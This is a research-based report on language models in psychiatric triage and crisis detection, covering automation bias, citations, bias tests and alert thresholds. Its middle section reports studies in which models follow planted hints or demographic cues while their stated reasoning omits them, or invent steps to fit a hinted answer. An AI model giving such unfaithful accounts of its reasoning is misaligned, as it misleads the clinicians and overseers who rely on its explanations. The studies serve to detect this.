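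The finding rests on only 48 decisions in which the doctor was right and the system wrong, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to see support for the system's, so her doubt, rather than the citation, may explain some of the switching. No group saw the answers without citations, so the citations' contribution to the overall gain is unknown.

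### Confidence and agreement

A tool could instead show the clinician how confident the model is in its answer. Yu and colleagues suggest labelling uncertain answers, or withholding an answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Either would help only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, every top recommendation came with a predicted chance of 70% to 80% that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. These predictions were equally high for the wrong recommendations, so clinicians could not have used them to spot the errors.

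Agreement between two analyses can also look like a sign of reliability. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw what the system concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the system more, although it was designed to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

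Psychiatry is very different from used cars, but an intake report could easily create the same impression by showing that a patient's questionnaire score and written answers both indicate low risk. Both come from the same person, and someone who plays down his distress on the questionnaire will probably do the same in his written answers.

### What the combined studies show

Reviews that pool many experiments give little evidence that explanations generally improve decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

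Results in medicine are similar. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, according to Medical Economics. *AI Consilium* cites a review of language models in which clinicians with a model's help did better on average than clinicians without it, although the results varied widely and many studies had a risk of bias.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an older pooled estimate that incorrect advice from clinical decision support made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. The estimate comes from a small group of studies on tasks such as reading heart tracings and giving drugs, but it is far better evidence of automation bias than the single 2004 article for which Cooley criticised the FDA.

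An average across many experiments can hide conditions in which explanations do work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the software's answer is easy compared with solving the problem. For example, solving a maze may take minutes, but checking a route drawn through it takes seconds. Mishra and colleagues also describe an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in particular. However, the inconsistencies have to be easy to see. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that they may have little effect in a long answer on a specialised subject.

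### Making the clinician decide first

If explanations often fail to help clinicians catch errors, a tool could instead hide its advice until the clinician has recorded her own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Mishra and colleagues add that such methods demand more effort. In 2023 Maslej and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored how these methods would affect decisions in psychiatric care.

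Clinicians who decide before seeing a system's advice can still be misled by it. Every doctor in the dermatology experiment recorded an answer before seeing the system's, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. They might have been misled more often if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment had no group that did.

The method could also make clinicians too stubborn. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A psychologist who has already written "routine" may defend that judgement against a correct warning. But *AI Consilium*, which reports a randomised trial from 2026, suggests that the order need not matter much. Doctors in the trial diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the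 AI gave its opinion first or second.

The design of the screen may also affect whether clinicians correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In an intake tool, a clinician might accept a rating with one click but have to write a paragraph to change it, perhaps because the service wants a record of every disagreement. Clinicians would then be less likely to correct the software's mistakes. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance but take more time.

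Chanda and colleagues propose testing other designs. The software could warn that its search found only weak evidence, or show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. It could also require an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer.

### Training and experience

The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, so training does not solve the problem. Training may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a language model that makes suggestions during a consultation, notes that doctors may benefit more from such tools after training in AI.

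Knowing about AI seems to make clinicians follow it less, which does not always improve their decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, the recommendations were right two times out of three. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians were with machine learning, the less accurate their choices were.

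Clinical experience offers more protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

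A service that gives intake assessments to its newest staff, assuming software will support them, may be relying on the people least able to resist the software's errors.

### From scans to psychiatric conversations

Most of these experiments used cases with an agreed answer, such as a confirmed blood disease or the right option in a multiple-choice question. They show fairly convincingly that wrong advice sways trained professionals, including psychiatrists choosing antidepressants. Nothing suggests that a clinician reading an intake report would be unaffected. The size of the effect is much less certain, because in several experiments the advice was wrong far more often than a usable tool's would be. Frequent errors can make people more careful, so they may be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

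The results on explanations are harder to apply to mental health care, because part of a psychiatric explanation is unusually easy to check. If software rates a patient as urgent and quotes the sentence in which she describes a plan to end her life, the clinician can find that sentence in seconds and can phone the patient to ask what she meant. A radiologist can't clarify a scan this way. Explanations that quote the patient might therefore work better than highlights on an X-ray.

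Other parts are hard to check, especially omissions. In the invented intake case, both of the software's reasons for the bereaved man's low rating were true, so a clinician who checked them would find nothing wrong unless she noticed that they left out his remark about not seeing the point of most days. The psychiatrists in the Canadian experiment were much less critical of summaries with important omissions than of bad treatment advice, which suggests that omissions would be easy to miss.

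Judging people may be closer to mental health care than reading scans is. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports experiments in which people assessed job applicants with help from AI. Wrong advice harmed their decisions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. But hiring the wrong person has very different consequences from missing a suicide risk, and recruiters have no clinical training.

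Clinicians and language models make different mistakes in psychiatric interviews, so each could in principle correct the other. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while the models more often marked a symptom as impossible to assess. The researchers also simulated using a model to settle disagreements between two clinicians, with no clinician having to decide whether to believe the model. The results were more accurate than choosing one of the two clinicians at random.

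Research on language models in mental health care has mostly tested the models alone. The 2026 review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 29 studies on screening and diagnosis. Only two followed patients prospectively, and the rest used past records or written and simulated cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, also from 2026, had to use a trial of physicians to illustrate automation bias.

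### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments tested how different explanations affect whether mental health clinicians catch planted errors in a language model's reading of a patient's own words. An experiment that did could use realistic intake conversations, after a panel of experienced clinicians had decided how urgent each one was. Participants would rate the urgency themselves, see the model's rating, and then choose what to do, such as phoning the patient that day or booking a routine appointment.

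The researchers would independently vary whether the rating is correct and which type of explanation accompanies it. Some participants would see only the rating. Others would also see the model's stated reasons, quotations from the patient, or quotations plus a list of worrying remarks that the rating did not take into account. Another group would see the rating before making any judgement of their own. The planted errors should include both false reassurance and false alarms, and the researchers should report the results for each separately.

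Such an experiment would need to be large, because it depends on the rare cases in which the software is wrong and the clinician alone would have been right. Suppose clinicians keep their correct judgement in 60% of these cases, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. They would need about 173 such cases in each group. If the software is wrong about one patient in ten, and clinicians alone would judge 70% of those patients correctly, only seven in every 100 decisions would be such cases. Each group would therefore need to make roughly 2,500 decisions, or 20 per clinician with 125 clinicians. The number would be somewhat higher in practice, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

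## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

A language model's stated reasons often do not show how it reached its answer. A model that rates a patient as low risk can list reasons that are true, relevant and clinically sensible, even though something else in the input determined the rating.

Reasons like these are plausible, meaning that readers find them convincing. They are faithful only if they also reflect what produced the rating. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), faithful reasons must affect the answer and include every factor that was important to it. They don't have to describe every calculation inside the model.

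Some researchers use "faithful" in a weaker sense. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) counted an explanation as faithful if it was true to the text ChatGPT had received, and between 91% and 96% of sampled explanations met this standard, depending on the dataset. ChatGPT therefore seldom misreported its input, but this does not show that the facts it mentioned led to its answer. A clinic that sees "95% faithful" in a sales brochure should ask which sense the company means.

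Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, but reasons it writes first can, because they become part of the text from which it calculates the answer. Researchers call step-by-step reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it. But the answer may not depend on the steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. Barez and colleagues also found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that a chain of thought shows how the model works.

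### Adding a cue

Researchers cannot fully trace how a model calculates its answer, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with an added cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, for example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its stated reasons mention the professor. If the reasons don't mention the professor, they have left out something that changed the answer. Answers also vary by chance, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run.

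*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the founding demonstration, in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team created one of their cues by reordering multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

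In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a similar study of reasoning models. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues.

These percentages depend heavily on the cue. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So a developer cannot apply a faithfulness score from one of these studies to a triage tool.

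Reading a model's reasoning is also a common way to monitor it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

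The result may exaggerate the problem, because the hint was blunt and developers train these models to do what users tell them. A pattern in the position of the correct answers, like the one Turpin and colleagues used, had hardly any effect on these newer models. But clinical text contains plenty of opinions. If a GP's referral letter described a student's symptoms as "probably exam stress", a model might adopt that view and then justify it by citing only the symptoms.

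Another kind of test removes the evidence the model cites. Afolabi and colleagues took one reasoning step at a time and deleted the words it had quoted from the question. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions and found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was 19.2% for symptoms, on which psychiatric diagnosis largely depends.

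Cited facts may have contributed to an answer even when the figures are low. If four symptoms all point to depression, removing any one of them should not change the diagnosis, even if all four contributed. This may partly explain the study's odd finding that cited concepts mattered less often when the model's answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Correct answers were probably more common on questions with plenty of evidence for the same answer. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that the models took shortcuts and rationalised them afterwards.

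In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits left the answer unchanged and the new detail unmentioned. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, one model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

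Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged it still defensible in 98.5% of them. An explanation doesn't always need to mention the patient's sex, but one that discusses the wrong form of a disease gives reasons for a different case. The 11 models were all small, so the rate may be lower in the larger models now available to companies.

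### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think the cue test is too strict, because any short account of a huge calculation leaves things out, so reasons that omit the cue may be incomplete rather than false. They applied other tests to explanations that had failed the cue test, and for some models more than half passed. One of these tests makes the model unlearn a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

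The researchers also had models explain the same answer many times. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the cue was in formatting or metadata, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also found that written reasoning could carry some of a cue's influence without mentioning the cue.

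This is a good argument against dismissing all stated reasons as invention, and Barez and colleagues also think such reasons are useful for communication and monitoring. The argument is less help to a clinician, because she reads one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation omits the fact that decided the rating, it will mislead her whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

### When the cue is the patient's sex or housing

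In triage, the cue can be a fact about the patient. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to rate written self-referrals. A 41-year-old describes four months of low mood, four hours' sleep a night, heavier drinking and thoughts that death would be a relief, but no plan. The patient still works and phones a sister every week. A tester changes only the patient's sex and housing, runs each version 50 times and records the most common rating.

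| Patient | Rating | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Woman renting a flat | Appointment within a week | Thoughts of death, poor sleep, heavier drinking |
| Man renting a flat | Routine waiting list | No plan, still working, weekly contact with his sister |
| Man living in a hostel | Call the same day | Thoughts of death, heavier drinking |

Every stated reason is clinical and true of all three versions. None mentions sex or housing, the only facts that differ. A clinician who opens the referral from the man renting a flat will find a sensible argument for putting him on the waiting list. She never sees the other versions, so she cannot know that the software would have offered a woman an earlier appointment.

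Housing may be a legitimate reason to act faster, since a man in a hostel might be hard to reach next week. If so, the software's explanation should include it so that the clinician can decide how much weight to give it.

Tests on real models have found such differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, models were also more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for unhoused patients, although the cases concerned bowel disease.

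Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, varied only sex and race in the records of 190 emergency patients. On a five-point scale where 1 is the most urgent, GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women 2.38 on average and white men 3.05. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally reduced the differences, though some racial differences remained in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant bias. Writing out reasoning may make ratings fairer, even if the text doesn't accurately describe how the model reached them.

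*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest psychiatric example. It tested ten models on invented descriptions of patients who differed only in characteristics such as race, sex and income. The models almost always diagnosed anorexia when the symptoms were clear. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they diagnosed depression in 71% of Latine patients, 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of white patients.

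McCalla and colleagues asked for a diagnosis but not for reasons, so their study cannot show whether an explanation would have mentioned race. But ambiguous cases are also the ones where a model could most easily write a credible clinical argument for either diagnosis.

### Checking the answer without knowing its cause

Even if a model's stated reasons are unfaithful, a clinician can still check its recommendation against the cited guideline and the patient's record.

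That could satisfy the American exemption's fourth criterion if the "basis" of a recommendation means the evidence for it, but not if it means whatever produced the recommendation. It would not satisfy European data protection law where it requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

Checking the answer works much better for some errors than for others.

| Error | What the clinician can check | Can she catch it? |
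|---|---|---|
| The report states that the patient has never taken an overdose, but the record shows one | The patient's record | Yes |
| The software applies advice for adults to a 15-year-old | The guideline | Yes |
| The software rates a man as less urgent than an identical woman | Nothing in his file reveals it | No, unless the rating is clearly wrong |
| The report omits a remark about giving away possessions | The full conversation | Only if she reads it all |

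She may miss even the errors she is able to catch, as the experiments on wrong advice showed. Hidden bias is harder to detect, because each biased rating may be defensible by itself. A developer or regulator can look for it by comparing the model's ratings of different versions of the same referral, as in the invented triage case.

Urgency is also difficult to check because reviewers may not agree on how severe a patient's symptoms are. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students reviewed 359 claims a language model made when explaining its estimates of the severity of patients' post-traumatic stress. They agreed moderately well on whether the patient's words supported a claim, but their agreement on whether the model had judged the severity correctly was close to chance, and the researchers dropped that question.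 A psychologist can therefore verify that a patient mentioned nightmares but still have no firm standard for deciding whether "moderate" was right.

### How often citations support the claims

A citation helps a clinician verify advice only if the source exists and supports the advice. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that language models have cited articles and books that do not exist, attributed information to the wrong source, and often given no references unless the user asked.

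*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* describes a small, early test in which researchers could not find 2 of the 30 references that ChatGPT gave in answers about prostate cancer. Most references supported the text, but the answers to four questions included one or two that did not support it directly. ChatGPT attached references to individual statements in only three answers. In the rest, it listed them at the end, so readers had to work out which source was meant to support which sentence.

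Software that retrieves documents before answering should invent fewer sources. However, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that answers produced this way can still contain false statements, and that tracing each fact in a complex answer to its source remains hard. A passage can also be real and relevant without settling the question, as happened with some of the wrong answers in the dermatology experiment.

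A clinic cannot tell from a high accuracy score how often citations support the text. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, point out that evaluations often measure whether AI output agrees with human judgements, not whether source documents support it. The early ChatGPT figures cannot replace testing a current product. A developer would need to sample its answers, split them into individual claims and have someone compare each claim with the cited passage.

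In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. That is reasonable if they read the relevant passage rather than just recognise the name of a respected journal, because the article may not make the claim that the model attributes to it.

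### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated reasons with its internal calculations. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it instead gave the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

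In another example, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that the fabrication was visible in the internal trace but not in the model's text.

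Methods for examining a model's internals cannot yet give a clinician a usable explanation of a triage rating. Barez and colleagues report that the detailed methods are hard to apply at scale, while the quicker ones give only coarse or correlational results. Most analyse one token at a time, but a clinical reason may depend on several sentences. Changing one part of a model to see what that part does can also have unintended effects elsewhere. A company that builds a triage tool on someone else's closed model may have no access to the model's internals.

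Some researchers are trying to build language models that are easier to inspect from the start, which is close to what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. So far these models perform worse than ordinary ones and would need to be much larger to match them.

For now, inspecting a model's internals is more useful to developers and researchers than to a psychologist reviewing a referral. It might help a developer find out how a patient's housing affects a rating, but the developer can check whether housing affects the rating at all by changing the housing details in the referral and running it again.

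## Is there time to review a crisis alert?

A developer can run the same referral fifty times to see whether a patient's housing affects the rating, but someone who receives a crisis alert may have to decide within minutes whether to contact the person it concerns, while other alerts wait. How long they can spend on each alert depends mostly on how many the software raises.

### From a message to an alert

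Crisis detection usually starts with software that reads a message, or the whole conversation so far, and produces a score estimating how likely the writer is to be in danger. The software may be a classifier, which is a program trained to sort text into categories, or a language model instructed to look for signs of risk. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a system built from three copies of GPT-4o. One talks to the user as a therapist, another monitors the conversation for risk, and the third fills in a structured assessment.

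The developer also chooses a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

After an alert, the system can show a helpline number, change its replies or pass the case to a person. ChatGPT does all of these. It displays local crisis lines. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applies safety guidelines more consistently. Under Trusted Contact, human reviewers decide whether to notify the contact the user chose.

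### Who reads the alerts

OpenAI aims to review these safety notifications in under an hour. Its announcement does not specify how much of the conversation the reviewers see, or whether the software shows them what triggered the alert. Adults get this review only if they have already named a contact, and NPR points out that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up.

In a health service, the reviewer is normally a clinician who can open the patient's record. At a crisis line, the operator is already talking to the caller, so an alert works as a second opinion. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* tested crisis-detection software on 1,057 calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. The best system identified high-risk calls with an F1 score of about 0.80, and analyzing the sound of the caller's voice as well as the words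 barely improved detection. Experts judged a GPT model's explanations clinically applicable, but this does not establish that operators would make better decisions with them.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Three rates determine how useful alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

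OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that this estimate could change significantly, but NPR still relied on the same data in September 2026.

Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users, about 1,500 of whom show such signs. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software flags 1,350 of them. With a specificity of 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. That makes 11,335 alerts, of which about 12% are correct. If each alert takes three minutes to review, the total is about 567 hours a week, or full-time work for 14 people.

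Raising the threshold reduces the work but misses more people. The rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | People missed | Positive predictive value | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 49,925 | 45 | 3% | 2,569 |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% | 567 |
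| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 999 | 450 | 51% | 102 |
| Very high | 40% | 99.99% | 600 | 100 | 900 | 86% | 35 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high saves 465 hours of review but misses another 300 people. OpenAI accepts that a system has to tolerate some false alerts to catch a useful share of real cases.

The table also assumes one alert per person, although someone in a long crisis could trigger dozens. ChatGPT has far more users than this example. NPR estimates that about a million of them discuss suicide or self-harm each week. If a million showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the medium threshold would require more than 9,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so the team presumably reviews a small fraction of these conversations.

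### How accurate recent models are

The assumed rates are close to those in a test on real messages. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their phones. Staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of the teenagers, and only 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, found 86% of those 749 with a specificity above 98%, yet only 36% of its flags were correct. If 0.15% of entries had been related to suicide, about 16% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

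A list of words and phrases that the researchers had adapted for teenagers found the same share of suicide-related entries, and 57% of its flags were correct. A simpler tool can therefore do better if its developers know how the users write. The list also gives a reviewer an exact explanation, because the matching phrase is the only reason for the flag.

Even a correct flag often did not indicate a crisis. The researchers estimated that only 14.5% of the suicide-related entries in one group of teenagers expressed the writer's own current, active and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration. The rest included worries about a friend, insults and memories of an earlier attempt.

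Changing the wording of a model's instructions can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* compared a language model with experts on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline. With instructions alone, the model identified low-risk cases with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%, so it would have labelled about half of the higher-risk cases as low risk. When the instructions included worked examples, sensitivity was 50% and specificity was 92%.

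Newer models do well in simulated conversations. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated users, most of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, which includes finding out what a reviewer would want to know, averaged 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. GPT-4o both played the users and scored the replies, but its scores matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items.

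These results concern how a chatbot responds, so they cannot replace the error rates of an alert system. A chatbot may reply sensibly to a suicidal message without alerting anyone. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a collection of published tests on an app company's website, cites a consumer health chatbot that displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thinking.

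Clinicians disagree about severity too. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians chose exactly the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. Some apparent software errors therefore reflect disagreement over the right answer, and a score such as 8.3 out of 10 would suggest more precision than clinicians have.

### Detecting a crisis and predicting a suicide

A crisis detector looks for signs of danger in what someone is writing now. Other software has the much harder task of predicting, usually from health records, who will attempt suicide over the coming months.

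*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, while 6% to 17% of positive predictions were correct. The researchers found that the algorithms were no better than traditional risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or prioritizing treatment. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment and effective aftercare, whatever their predicted risk.

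They also calculated how one hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations. Among people who had left hospital after self-harm, 66% of its predictions of further self-harm would be correct. In the general population, 0.1% of its predictions of suicide would be correct. This percentage, the positive predictive value, is of little use to a clinic unless the developer also describes the population.

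Asking people directly about suicidal thoughts also misses many who are in danger. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that among American veterans in care, 72% of suicides were by patients whose answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question had not indicated suicidal thoughts. A reassuring answer should therefore not cancel an alert triggered by something the patient wrote.

### REACH VET

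The Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme has used a model to predict suicide risk across the United States since 2017. Unlike a chatbot alert, it gives clinicians days to respond. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) describes the procedure. Each month, the model lists the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator has a week to assign each patient to a clinician, who then has another week to look for gaps in the patient's care, contact the patient and discuss the increased statistical risk.

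The model version GAO examined was a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the results. It used 61 variables from the health record, such as earlier suicide attempts and psychiatric diagnoses, and the programme tells clinicians which of them contributed to a patient's risk. This can reveal an unmet need even if the patient is not suicidal. An official at one facility told GAO that the model had picked out newly diagnosed cancer patients who were often in hospital but getting no mental health care.

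The model's predictions were poor. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied it to records from five months of 2018. In an average month it flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. Patients it had not flagged accounted for 98.1% of suicides. Even a perfect model that flagged this many people would have had a positive predictive value below 3%, because only about 180 patients died by suicide each month. Of the flagged patients, 5.2% either attempted suicide or died by it.

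A weak predictor can still direct help to people who benefit from it. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared flagged patients with similar patients from before the programme and with patients just below the cut-off. The programme was associated with a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans, but no change in deaths.

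Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to 24 months and again found no association between the program and suicide deaths. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference would have required about 1.4 million patients, so a modest benefit remains possible. None of these studies tested whether the reasons shown to clinicians contributed to the results.

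Staff at all seven facilities GAO consulted said they already knew most of the patients on the list. But about 76% of the patients the model identified had no earlier warning of high suicide risk in their records. Both can be true, since a clinician may see a patient every month without recognising the danger.

The health service replaced the model in June 2025. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the new version combines several methods, draws on 650 variables and identifies more cases. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Its predictions may be better, but they will be harder to explain. The old model's weights explained each score exactly, whereas a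 short list of reasons from the new one would probably be an approximation, with the weaknesses Rudin describes.

### What false alerts cost

A mistaken helpline message irritates a user only for a moment. Changing the chatbot's replies can do more damage, even when the alert is correct. Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the language model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. They warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned and stop looking for help.

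Human review intrudes on a user's privacy before anyone contacts them. In the example with one million users, every week reviewers would read the private conversations of 9,985 people who had shown no explicit sign of planning suicide.

The most intrusive response is to send the police. If the chatbot in the example did this after every alert, about 88% of the visits would be to people who were not in danger. A visit can frighten someone, reveal their private thoughts to their family, or lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital. A person who is in danger may also find it humiliating and hide such thoughts in future.

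Reviewers can prevent many of these visits. If they judged 95% of alerts correctly, they would pass on 1,283 real cases and 499 false ones, so 72% of visits would go to the right people. If they judged only 75% correctly, that share would fall to 29%, and they would dismiss about 338 people who had shown signs of planning suicide. Many false alerts, such as song lyrics, should be easy to dismiss, but the teenagers' messages suggest that others will not be.

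These drawbacks are a reason to set a separate threshold for each response. A chatbot can show a helpline number at a low score because nobody needs to review it. Contacting a friend or relative should require a higher score and a human decision, and calling the police should require a person to have read evidence of immediate danger.

### What a reviewer can use in three minutes

The most useful explanation is the passage that triggered the alert, with the messages around it. If a boy writes "I'm going to kill myself if we get more homework", the next few messages will often show whether he was joking. The reviewer can read the messages in seconds and does not need to know how the software calculated its score. It matters less here whether the explanation is faithful, because the reviewer is judging the boy's situation and his words are direct evidence of it.

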